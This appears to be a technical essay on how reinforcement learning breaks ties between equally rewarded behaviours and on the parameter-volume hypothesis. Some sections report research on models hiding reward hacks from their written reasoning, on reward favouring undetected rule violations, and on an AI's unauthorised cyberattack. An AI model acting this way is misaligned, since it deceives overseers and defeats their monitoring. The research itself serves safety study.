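### When the scores are only nearly equal

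Critics can also object that exact ties in reward are rare outside toy examples. A real reward function usually includes small terms for speed, smoothness or length, and almost any difference in behaviour will change one of them.

Suppose the grid's designer deducts 0.001 from the return for every turn. A wall-hugging path has one turn, and a path that zigzags across the grid has seven. Wall-hugging paths now earn between 0.001 and 0.006 more than any other route, on a return of about 0.43. Strictly speaking, the third premise is then false, and reward could explain why the 19 agents hug the walls.

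Whether such a small reward gap explains the behaviour depends on how strongly training responds to it. The gap's effect can grow over many updates or be outweighed by other influences. The smaller the gap, the more this explanation needs separate evidence that training amplified it. In the grid, the researcher could remove the deduction and train 20 more agents. If 19 of them still stay close to the walls, the deduction was not needed for the behaviour. If they spread out over the 70 paths, it probably was.

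The argument also requires comparing policies by the quantity that the training algorithm used. A published success rate often leaves out terms that were part of the training reward, such as the peg controllers' movement penalties.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

A training run at Google shows how two very different changes in behaviour can produce the same figure. Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Some also learn reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn reward without doing the intended task. For example, a model asked to write a program may write one that only prints the outputs the tests check for. Developers read the reasoning partly because models often mention such shortcuts there.

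Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes figures from a run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
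| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If training penalises a model for shortcuts that show in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. The 61% fall is about equally likely under either explanation, so the fall alone does not show which happened. The solutions provide better evidence. Features associated with hacking became more common in them, but should have become rarer if the model had been taking fewer shortcuts.

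Much of the 61% fall in vocabulary seems to have come from the model writing less about each shortcut, rather than openly mentioning far fewer shortcuts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, mentioning 89 and keeping quiet about 11. If the 26% rise in hacking features means that it took 126 at the end, it mentioned about 80 and kept quiet about 46. The number it mentioned would then have fallen by only about 10%, while the number it kept quiet about roughly quadrupled. This is a rough calculation, because the features are only signs of hacking.

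Reward does seem to explain part of this result. Talk about hacking became rarer in the run where training acted on the reasoning, but stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden during training. Google reasonably takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decrease. The comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it does not show that the pressure also caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking.

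It is less clear why the model became quieter instead of giving up shortcuts. On problems it could solve properly, an honest solution and an unmentioned shortcut might earn the same reward, in which case reward would favour neither. On problems that were too hard for it, the unmentioned shortcut would earn more. The model also took some shortcuts silently at the start of the run, so training had examples to reinforce. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing easy problems with hard ones, which the published totals do not allow.

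Google tries to keep one source of such pressure out of its training. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. The aim is to keep the reward the same whether or not the model mentions a shortcut. Other influences, such as habits from earlier training, then determine how much the model discloses. This removes one direct way that training could make the model less open, though it does not guarantee openness.

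### How much can be inferred from selection

Researchers have long disagreed about how far they can predict a trained agent's behaviour from the fact that training selects for reward. Much of the disagreement followed the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, in which the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that a trained agent therefore need not aim at reward. The debate was largely about agents' goals, but it also raised the question of whether researchers can predict behaviour from selection alone, or must also explain how the learning algorithm would produce that behaviour.

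Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's parameters in small steps that improve its score. Those who infer a lot from selection therefore argue that if model A scores better than model B, we already have a strong reason to expect training to find A. They accept that the search may have quirks, but think a critic should say which quirk would prevent training from finding A. If an agent understands its situation well, they expect training to move it over time towards a policy of choosing whatever is expected to earn reward, because that policy will outscore one of trying to complete the task whenever the two require different actions.

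Those who ask for the mechanism answer that a policy's high score makes no difference if training never reaches that policy. One of their examples is a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows little about animals. The gunsmith predicts that wolves will evolve sniper rifles, because rifles would help them catch more prey. Rifles would give wolves that advantage, but no series of mutations would produce a wolf with a rifle.

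Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation, because the agent learns only from what it has tried. Suppose a video game contains a glitch that gives a million points after an exact sequence of 300 actions. Even if the agent chose each correct action with probability 0.9, it would complete the sequence about once in 50 trillion attempts. Selection for return would therefore almost certainly not produce a policy that uses the glitch, even though such a policy has by far the highest return.

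How serious this limitation is depends on the algorithm. In another example from the debate, an agent has learned to collect raspberries worth 1 point each, and a blueberry worth 100 points lies at the end of a maze. If the agent learns only from its own attempts and has stopped exploring the maze, it will never learn to fetch the blueberry. A critic of the example replied that an agent that plans ahead with a model of its environment could predict the 100 points and go straight for them. Both claims can be correct, since they concern different kinds of agent. Whether an agent fetches the blueberry therefore depends on how it learns and plans, as well as on the size of the reward.

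The mechanism side's second argument applies even when training explores thoroughly. Training that rewards human approval gives equal support to a policy that always seeks approval and one that seeks it until next year and then does something else, because the two have behaved identically so far. The second policy may well be less likely because it is more complicated, but that is a claim about inductive bias, so anyone who makes it is no longer relying on selection for reward.

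Selection for reward can give us reason to expect a behaviour B, even without a detailed account of the mechanism, when policies with and without B both occur during training and those with B earn more reward. Animal breeders produced faster horses this way without knowing any genetics, because some horses were already faster than others. The inference is weak if B never occurs during training. If B and its alternative earn the same reward, selection for reward gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

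*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) discusses an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack. The paper analyses training in which an agent gains reward for accomplishing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the agent gains 1 for accomplishing the mission, must break a rule to do so, and loses 5 if caught. If the monitor catches 10% of violations, the average reward is 0.5 for breaking the rule and 0 for obeying it. If the monitor catches 30%, the average reward for breaking the rule falls to −0.5.

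Baum concludes that when breaking safety rules increases reward even after penalties, training can favour treating the rules as obstacles. The paper also argues that separate alignment training may not solve the problem. An agent that can tell alignment training from task training could obey the rules in alignment training and break them during tasks. It would score as well in alignment training as an agent that always obeys, and better in task training.

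The argument is stronger than an inference from a high score because it rests on a difference in reward between obeying and breaking the rules. It shows which behaviour the reward would favour, but not whether the reward caused the attack. A model might also attack a system because it had learned to be persistent from harmless tasks, or because it misjudged what its instructions allowed. To attribute the attack to reward for breaking rules, an investigator would need training records that show the model attempting similar violations, often escaping detection and earning more reward than when it obeyed.

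## How policy-gradient training chooses between equally rewarded behaviours

A learning algorithm can treat two behaviours differently even when they earn the same reward. Policy-gradient methods, a common way to train language models on reward, sample actions from the current policy and raise the probability of those that do better than average. If two behaviours are equally good, the one that the policy already samples more often gets more of these increases. With only three actions, the result can be calculated exactly.

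### Three actions, two of them equally good

Suppose a policy makes a single choice between three actions. Actions 1 and 2 earn a reward of 1, and action 3 earns 0. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so its average reward, r̄, is 0.4.

The policy stores one adjustable number for each action, called a logit and written θ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

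πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

The policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise the average reward. Increasing θᵢ raises πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and lowers every other πⱼ at the rate πᵢπⱼ. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

∂r̄/∂θᵢ = πᵢrᵢ − πᵢ Σⱼ πⱼrⱼ = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

The difference rᵢ − r̄ is the action's advantage, so each logit moves by the action's probability times its advantage.

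| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.18 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.24 |

Actions 1 and 2 have the same advantage, but action 1 gets three times the increase because the policy samples it three times as often. The logarithm of π₁/π₂ equals θ₁ − θ₂, so it changes at the rate

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − r̄)

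Here t is training time, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, in the limit of very small steps. The rate of change starts at 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and stays positive as long as action 1 is ahead and the policy still makes some mistakes.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the general form of this equation for any two outcomes. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives a similar one for GRPO, a common method for training language models on problems with checkable answers. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average.

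### Concentration and amplification

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved a proposition about this process for any number of options. They assume softmax probabilities, exact gradients, very small steps and rewards that are not all equal. The proposition has two parts:

1. Concentration: the probability of every option with less than the maximum reward goes to zero.
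2. Amplification: if two options both earn the maximum reward and one starts with a higher probability, the ratio of the higher probability to the lower one keeps increasing.

Geodesic gives a short proof of amplification. Softmax probabilities never reach zero, so worse options always keep some probability and the average reward stays below the maximum. Both leading options therefore always have the same positive advantage. The log-ratio between them rises whenever the first is ahead, so the first can never fall back to a tie.

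The proof of concentration is longer in general, but in the three-action example a conserved quantity makes it short and also shows what happens to action 2. Consider exp(−θ) for each of the two good actions. By the chain rule, its rate of change is −exp(−θᵢ) × πᵢ(1 − r̄). Since πᵢ is exp(θᵢ) divided by the softmax's normalising sum Z, the two exponentials cancel and leave −(1 − r̄)/Z. This is the same for both actions, so

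exp(−θ₁) − exp(−θ₂) = constant

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't affect the probabilities, so we can set each starting logit to the logarithm of its probability. The two exponentials then start at 3.33 and 10, and the second always exceeds the first by 6.67. The ratio of the probabilities is

π₁/π₂ = exp(−θ₂)/exp(−θ₁) = 1 + 6.67/exp(−θ₁)

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether action 1, the leader, ends up with all the probability or the best options settle at an uneven split. We can answer this from the changes in the logits, which add up to zero (0.18 + 0.06 − 0.24 in the first update), so the sum of the logits is constant. If exp(−θ₁) levelled off above zero, exp(−θ₂) would level off too, and the fixed sum would keep θ₃ finite. Action 3 would then keep some probability, so exp(−θ₁) would go on falling at a steady rate, which is a contradiction. Therefore exp(−θ₁) falls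 to zero, the ratio grows without limit and action 1's probability goes to 1. The same reasoning applies to larger problems with a single leader among the best options.

Solving the equations for the example shows how slowly this happens.

| Training time | Average reward | Action 1 | Action 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| 8.6 | 0.9 | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| 59 | 0.99 | 95% | 4.0% | 24 |
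| 520 | 0.999 | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74 |
| 5,050 | 0.9999 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 232 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, reaching the last row would take about 50,000 updates. The log-ratio's rate of change first rises from 0.12 to about 0.14. It then falls because the advantage shrinks as mistakes become rare, and it is 0.07 when the reward is 0.9. Lochab and colleagues describe the divergence as accelerating, because a wider gap between the probabilities produces a larger push, but this holds only if the advantage stays fixed.

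Much of the change in behaviour also comes after most of the gain in reward. As the reward rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the ratio grows from 8 to 74. Someone watching only the reward curve would see training level off and miss that one of two equally good actions was disappearing.

### The same rewards under other algorithms

Amplification depends on the algorithm. Natural policy gradient is a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities, where ordinary policy gradient measures how far it moves the logits. Barzdukas and colleagues note that this removes the probability from the update, so each logit simply rises at the rate of its reward:

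πᵢ(t) ∝ πᵢ(0) exp(rᵢt)

Training multiplies the probabilities of the two good actions by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 3 to 1 while the probability of action 3 goes to zero. The policy ends up choosing the two good actions with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Evolutionary game theory calls these dynamics the "replicator equation" and uses them to describe competing types in a population.

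Another common approach is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σᵢ πᵢ log(πᵢ/π₀ᵢ)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises the reward minus this penalty. This policy is the starting policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that they sum to 1. Behaviours with equal rewards are multiplied by the same factor, so this policy also keeps the 3 to 1 ratio.

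An entropy bonus instead rewards the policy for spreading its choices. Entropy is −Σᵢ πᵢ log πᵢ, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. With a bonus of τ times the entropy, the best policy is proportional to exp(r/τ), whatever the starting probabilities, so the two good actions get equal shares. Lochab and colleagues prove that a small enough bonus favours an even spread over all correct answers. They also state that wrong answers get no probability, which is slightly too strong. Action 3 has reward 0, so its weight before normalisation is exp(0/τ) = 1, and it keeps a tiny share.

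| Method | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural policy gradient | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.74995 | 0.24998 | 0.00007 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.1 | 0.49999 | 0.49999 | 0.00002 |

Every row has the same reward and starting policy, so the difference comes entirely from the algorithm's inductive bias. The rows with a penalty or bonus show the policies that training would eventually settle on. Under ordinary policy gradient, a KL penalty is zero at the start, so the ratio first rises above 3 and only later returns to 3. With a very weak penalty, a run could stop long before then.

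Sinha and colleagues claim that maximising expected return inevitably makes a policy collapse onto one outcome, whatever the optimisation algorithm. Natural policy gradient is a counterexample, because it maximises the same expected return and keeps the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded outcomes. Their theorem is sound, but it assumes softmax probabilities and ordinary gradients. They propose dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome, which cancels the advantage of being sampled more often. The policy can then settle on probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the example, these probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In their test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four.

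Published analyses disagree about how GRPO treats correct answers. Lochab and colleagues conclude that it amplifies whichever correct answer is already most probable. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, conclude that, without sampling noise, it leaves the ratios between correct answers' probabilities unchanged. They disagree because they make different assumptions about how an update changes the policy. Lochab and colleagues apply ordinary gradients to the logits, while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the same replicator dynamics as natural policy gradient.

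Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find different outcomes for two other methods under their assumptions. STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, shifts all the probability to whichever correct solution is already most likely. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, pushes the preferred responses towards equal probability.

### Tasks with more than one step

For tasks with many steps, Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved which optimal policy natural policy gradient reaches. They assume finite numbers of situations and actions, a separate set of probabilities for each situation, exact gradients and very small steps. They measure the distance of a policy π from the starting policy π₀ by

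D(π, π₀) = Σₛ d(s) KL( π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s) )

where d(s) is the occupancy of situation s under π, added up over all actions. Training converges to the optimal policy with the smallest distance from the starting policy. Müller and Cayci also show that the policy at training time t is exactly the one that maximises the return minus D/t. Natural policy gradient therefore behaves like a KL penalty that gradually weakens, which is why the two methods agree in the three-action example.

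Suppose the agent always starts in the far corner of the five-by-five grid, γ is 0.9, and the starting policy chooses all four moves with equal probability in every cell. The theorem then predicts that natural policy gradient will end with a policy that mixes all 70 shortest paths. Each of the two paths along the edges has a probability of about 2.0%, slightly more than the 1.4% it would have if all 70 were equally likely. If 19 out of 20 agents followed the edges, natural policy gradient with exact gradients and this starting policy could not explain it.

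An earlier paper, *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021), studied a related algorithm that estimates the value of actions as it learns. Müller and Cayci describe its result as a bound on the distance from the optimal policy with the highest entropy. That bound can grow slowly with the number of updates, whereas Müller and Cayci prove that the policy converges.

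Much less is known about ordinary policy gradient in tasks with many steps. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) handles ties by summing the probabilities of all the optimal actions. This total is enough to study how quickly the reward approaches its maximum, but it does not show how the probability is divided among them. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) proves its convergence rates only for tasks with a unique optimal policy and questions whether the earlier proof handles ties correctly.

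### How early samples decide

The calculations so far use exact gradients. A real training run estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, so it can break a tie that exact gradients would preserve.

Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the algorithm samples eight actions. By chance it draws action 1 three times, action 2 once and action 3 four times, so the average reward in this group is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the logit of action 1 rises by 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.1875 and that of action 2 by 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.0625, which makes action 1 about 13% more likely than action 2. Action 1 will probably appear more often than action 2 in the next group too, and amplification would then widen the gap.

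Geodesic simulated this with a GRPO-like update that does not rescale rewards. All runs started with the two good actions equally likely. With small groups and a high learning rate, the runs ended with very different mixtures of the two actions. With larger groups, a lower learning rate and more updates, the runs stayed closer to the path of the exact gradient, which keeps the two actions equally likely.

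*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this sampling noise to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The typical error in one update is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group size halves the error. Dividing the learning rate by four also divides each error by four, but the run then needs four times as many updates to make the same progress. The errors partly cancel across updates, so their combined effect also halves.

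Sampling noise also weakens the guarantees for other algorithms. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar point out that an algorithm that only preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded actions does not restore that ratio once noise has changed it. A run of natural policy gradient that starts at 3 to 1 can therefore drift to a different ratio. An entropy bonus, by contrast, pushes the actions back towards equal probabilities.

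Once an action is rare, it may not be sampled for many updates. In the earlier table, action 2 is down to 1.3% when the reward reaches 0.999, so a group of eight samples includes it only about 10% of the time. Lochab and colleagues call such losses irreversible. Recovery is very unlikely in practice but still possible, because softmax never reduces an action's probability to zero. In their small simulation with three correct answers, an answer that started ahead took most of the probability, and when all three started equal, an arbitrary one did.

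Drift and amplification continue only while the policy still makes mistakes. If every response in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the group does not change the policy. At 99% accuracy, about 92% of groups of eight contain no mistakes, so the mixture of correct answers to an easy prompt can nearly stop changing before one answer dominates.

### Hidden patterns behind the same behaviour

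Different internal processes can also produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward, as in the taxi networks. Geodesic models this with a policy that first selects one of three hidden "cognitive patterns" and then acts according to it. The "ineffective" pattern usually fails the task. The "aligned" and "misaligned" patterns succeed equally often in training, but the misaligned one leads to different behaviour outside training.

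The reward depends only on the action, so the effective reward of a pattern is the average reward of the actions it produces. The aligned and misaligned patterns have the same effective reward, and the ineffective pattern has a lower one. Mathematically, this is the same as the three-action problem, with patterns in place of actions.

Geodesic ran three simulations with the same initial success rate but different initial shares of the aligned and misaligned patterns. Their success rates during training were indistinguishable. Outside training, only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern did well.

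The difference can be large. Suppose, as before, that the aligned pattern starts at 30% and the misaligned one at 10%, that both always succeed in training, and that the misaligned one always fails outside it. When ordinary policy gradient reaches 99.9% success in training, the policy succeeds 98.6% of the time outside it. Swapping the two starting shares leaves the training curve unchanged but reduces success outside training to 1.3%. Natural policy gradient would eventually give 75% success outside training with the original shares and 25% with the swapped ones.

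An entropy bonus on the visible actions would not make the hidden patterns equally likely. Both patterns produce the same actions in training, so they receive the same bonus as well as the same reward. A KL penalty on the actions has the same limitation.

These simulations show what would happen if the patterns existed and training changed only how often the policy used each one. Barzdukas and colleagues built language models to have this kind of structure and found similar selection during training, though these models may not resemble ordinary ones.

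### What the three-action model leaves out

In the model, each action has its own logit, but the responses of a language model share billions of parameters, so an update that makes one response more likely usually makes similar responses more likely too. This affects which behaviour training favours. Suppose one good action starts at 30% and another good behaviour has four variants that start at 10% each. Training favours the single action if each variant has its own logit, but it favours the four variants, which together start at 40%, if they share one.

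Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, account for this sharing. They measure how much an update on one response changes the probability of another, and group responses whose probabilities change in similar ways into "strategies". On a set of mathematics problems, these groups broadly matched recognisable solution methods. Huang, Xu and Li also prove that, under certain assumptions about the learning rate and response length, training with GRPO or either of two related methods will probably concentrate the policy on a single strategy for each problem.

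Huang and colleagues also report that accuracy fell abruptly late in training and attribute this to the loss of alternative strategies. The three-action model can't produce such a fall, because following its exact gradient never lowers the average reward. A model that loses a strategy on one problem may also lose the ability to use it on another that needs it.

The result for the KL penalty also changes when the policy cannot represent every possible distribution. When a model is too simple to be both varied and accurate, training with a weak penalty favours accuracy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports simulations with bigram models, which choose each symbol using only the one before it. With a weak penalty, nearly all outputs became valid for each of eight random starting models, but their variety collapsed. Other bigram models were much closer to the intended varied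 distribution, but one of them produced valid outputs only 43% of the time on average.

The three-action model also has only one task, while a language model trains on many prompts. A trait that the reward ignores can then become more common because it tends to occur in good responses. Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

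Here s is the amount of the trait in a response, and ω is the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to gain probability. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with response quality and less common when the correlation was negative. The reward function was the same in every case and never included the trait. Training on other prompts can therefore favour one of two responses that earn equal rewards on the same prompt.

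Some evidence from language models fits the replicator equation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of this type to forecast, from the model before reward training, how common behaviours will become during that training. The log-odds of a behaviour change in proportion to its reward advantage, so a behaviour with no advantage should stay equally common. The forecasts include misbehaviours that an automatic grader detected. But forecasts for behaviours that differ in reward do not test what happens when rewards are exactly equal. In that case, the replicator equation predicts that the ratio between two behaviours stays constant, while ordinary policy gradient on separate logits predicts that it grows.

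## Why some policies take up more of parameter space than others

Many different settings of a neural network's parameters produce the same policy. Some policies come from far more settings than others, which could make training more likely to reach them even when other policies earn the same reward.

A robot with two sensors shows how uneven the shares can be. The sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. The robot turns left if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and right otherwise. There are four combinations of readings and therefore 16 deterministic policies. The table shows how often each kind of policy comes up if an engineer draws w₁, w₂ and b independently from a standard normal distribution.

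| Kind of policy | Number of policies | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always makes the same turn | 2 | 27.7% |
| Turn depends on one sensor only | 4 | 4.8% |
| Turns differently in just one of the four cases | 8 | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Turn depends on whether the sensors agree | 2 | 0 |

These probabilities are the policies' parameter volumes. Suppose that training rewards only left turns, and that the two sensors are never both on during training. Two policies earn the maximum reward. One always turns left, and the other turns right only when both sensors are on. Their volumes are 27.7% and 1.5%, so 95% of the parameter settings that earn the maximum reward produce the policy that also turns left when both sensors are on. Counting policies instead would give each policy a share of one half. Hubinger proposed counting implementations instead of functions, and measuring volume is one way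 to do this.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that assigns a behaviour to each parameter setting. Larger networks have many more ways for different settings to produce the same behaviour. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) uses networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. Multiplying all the weights in one layer of such a network by the same positive number doesn't change which output is largest. Some weights may also have no effect, such as those attached to a pixel that is blank in every image.

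### The volume hypothesis

According to the volume hypothesis, training reaches each low-loss solution roughly in proportion to its volume. (Loss measures how badly a network does on its training task. For a policy, the shortfall in return plays the same role.) Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish several versions. In the strong version, training draws a parameter setting θ from the Bayesian posterior distribution:

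p(θ) ∝ ρ(θ) exp(−L(θ))

Here ρ is the distribution of initial parameters and L is the training loss. If all the settings in two groups have the same loss, the probability of each group is proportional to its volume under ρ. The two-sensor robot would then turn left in the missing case after 95% of training runs.

Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false for real networks. In a valley of the loss with steep sides and a shallow floor, gradient descent moves down the sides much faster than along the floor, so its results do not spread through the valley as the posterior would. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of data, would sample from a posterior of this kind if the errors in its steps were equally large in all directions and stayed the same throughout training, according to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic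 Gradient Descent* (2017). In practice, the errors are larger in steeper directions.

The basin version therefore compares only whole regions of low loss. It holds that the probability of ending in a region is proportional to the region's volume, however the results spread out inside it. Scherlis and Belrose also write the odds between two low-loss regions A and B as a sum:

log [ P(A) / P(B) ] = log [ vol(A) / vol(B) ] + log [ density(A) / density(B) ]

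The density of a region is the average factor by which training has raised the probability of its settings since initialisation. The equation is always true. The strong version adds that the last term is zero when the losses are equal, and a weaker version adds only that the volume term is larger than the last term.

The last term isn't zero for the two-sensor robot. Peleg and Hein cite a proof that, when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin. If the robot learns by imitating left turns in the three training cases, the widest-margin solution has w₁ and w₂ at zero and b positive. With enough training, every run therefore ends with a robot that always turns left. The volume estimate is correct about which policy is likelier, but it puts that policy's probability at 95% instead of 100%.

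### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Nobody can list all the parameter settings that give a large network its behaviour, so Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of a region around one trained network. The region contains every setting that can be reached by moving in a straight line from the trained network before the average KL divergence between the original and new outputs reaches 0.01.

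To estimate the region's volume, they pick random directions and find the distance r to its edge along each one. If the network has n parameters, the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to rⁿ, so the region's volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions.

With a realistic number of samples, this average comes out far too small. In a network with 1,000 parameters, a ray that is 10% longer than another contributes 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹, times as much to the average. Most of the volume therefore lies along rare, long rays that random sampling misses. Scherlis and Belrose correct for this with importance sampling, which means sampling the promising directions more often and then dividing by the extra attention they received. They stretch each random direction towards parameters that seem to have little effect on the loss, using records that the Adam optimiser keeps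 of recent squared gradients. The estimate is then

volume ≈ C · (1/k) Σᵢ ( rᵢ / |vᵢ| )ⁿ

where k is the number of rays, vᵢ is the i-th direction after stretching, rᵢ is the distance to the edge along it, and C is a constant that depends only on n.

Some rays never reach the edge of the region, because the parameters they change have no effect on the network's outputs for the test inputs. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each part of a ray by its probability under the distribution of initial weights. The result is the probability that a randomly initialized network falls in the region.

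For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimate is about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). Scherlis and Belrose compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The estimate is in effect a lower bound, because it could be too low by millions of powers of ten but has at most a 1 in 10ᵐ chance of being too high by m powers of ten. It also corresponds to about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits needed to store a parameter at ordinary precision, so it is a poor measure of how much the model has learned.

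Comparisons between networks are more useful. Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, one normally and one "poisoned" by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both did well on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network did worse on new ones. At the end of training, it also occupied a smaller region of parameter space, even when Scherlis and Belrose measured the regions using only the ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

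This result fits the volume hypothesis, but it compares only two networks, and the error in each estimate is unknown. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger region. Its region became the smaller of the two only after about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. The experiment also doesn't measure how often ordinary training ends in either region.

### Random networks compared with trained ones

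Earlier experiments tested more directly whether gradient descent is needed to explain which solution appears. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis under that name and tested it with "guess-and-check", which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. The procedure is much like the random weight guessing on control tasks.

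Their network had more than 10,000 parameters and learned to distinguish two kinds of image from 2 to 32 examples. It was large enough that it could have classified every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images incorrectly. Even so, the random networks did about as well on the test images as networks trained with SGD. The comparison was between networks with similar losses, after adjusting for the scale of their weights. In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this matching.

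Peleg and Hein found a second problem. Chiang and colleagues had drawn SGD's initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, an unusually wide range. A network with such large weights gives very confident outputs, so once it classifies all the training images correctly, its loss is already low and learning nearly stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 successful networks for each method. With the large initial weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With standard initial weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check's barely changed.

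They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the training images perfectly, but SGD improved almost all of them on the test images. In this experiment, the solutions that SGD tends to find take up only a small part of the volume that fits the data. Making the networks wider improved SGD's results but barely changed those of guess-and-check, while making them deeper tended to worsen both.

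Mingard and colleagues had reached a more favourable result with far more data. They used SGD to train a million networks on 10,000 images to tell even digits from odd ones, stopping each run once the network made no training errors. They then estimated the distribution of functions computed by random networks that fit the same images, and drew a million samples from it. They treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to a set of 100 test images.

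There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, but 913 labelings appeared in both the SGD runs and the random samples. These 913 accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples, and a labeling's probabilities under the two methods were usually within a factor of ten of each other. On average, the SGD runs got 1.88% of the test images wrong, and the random samples got 1.61% wrong.

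The main criticism is that Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, instead of sampling real random networks. The test was also fairly coarse. A network with a 1.9% error rate makes about two mistakes on 100 images, and Mingard and colleagues found that some images are much more likely to be misclassified than others. The two methods could therefore agree on most functions simply because both tend to misclassify the same few images.

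*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) argues that the amount of training data explains why the earlier results conflict. The researchers studied networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1. They sampled these networks with a random walk through the possible weights that avoids accuracies it has already visited often. The correction needed to visit all accuracies equally gives an estimate of how many networks have each accuracy. The table shows their results for one architecture learning all ten digits. The random figure is the most common test accuracy among networks that classify every training image correctly.

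| Training images | Random networks | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

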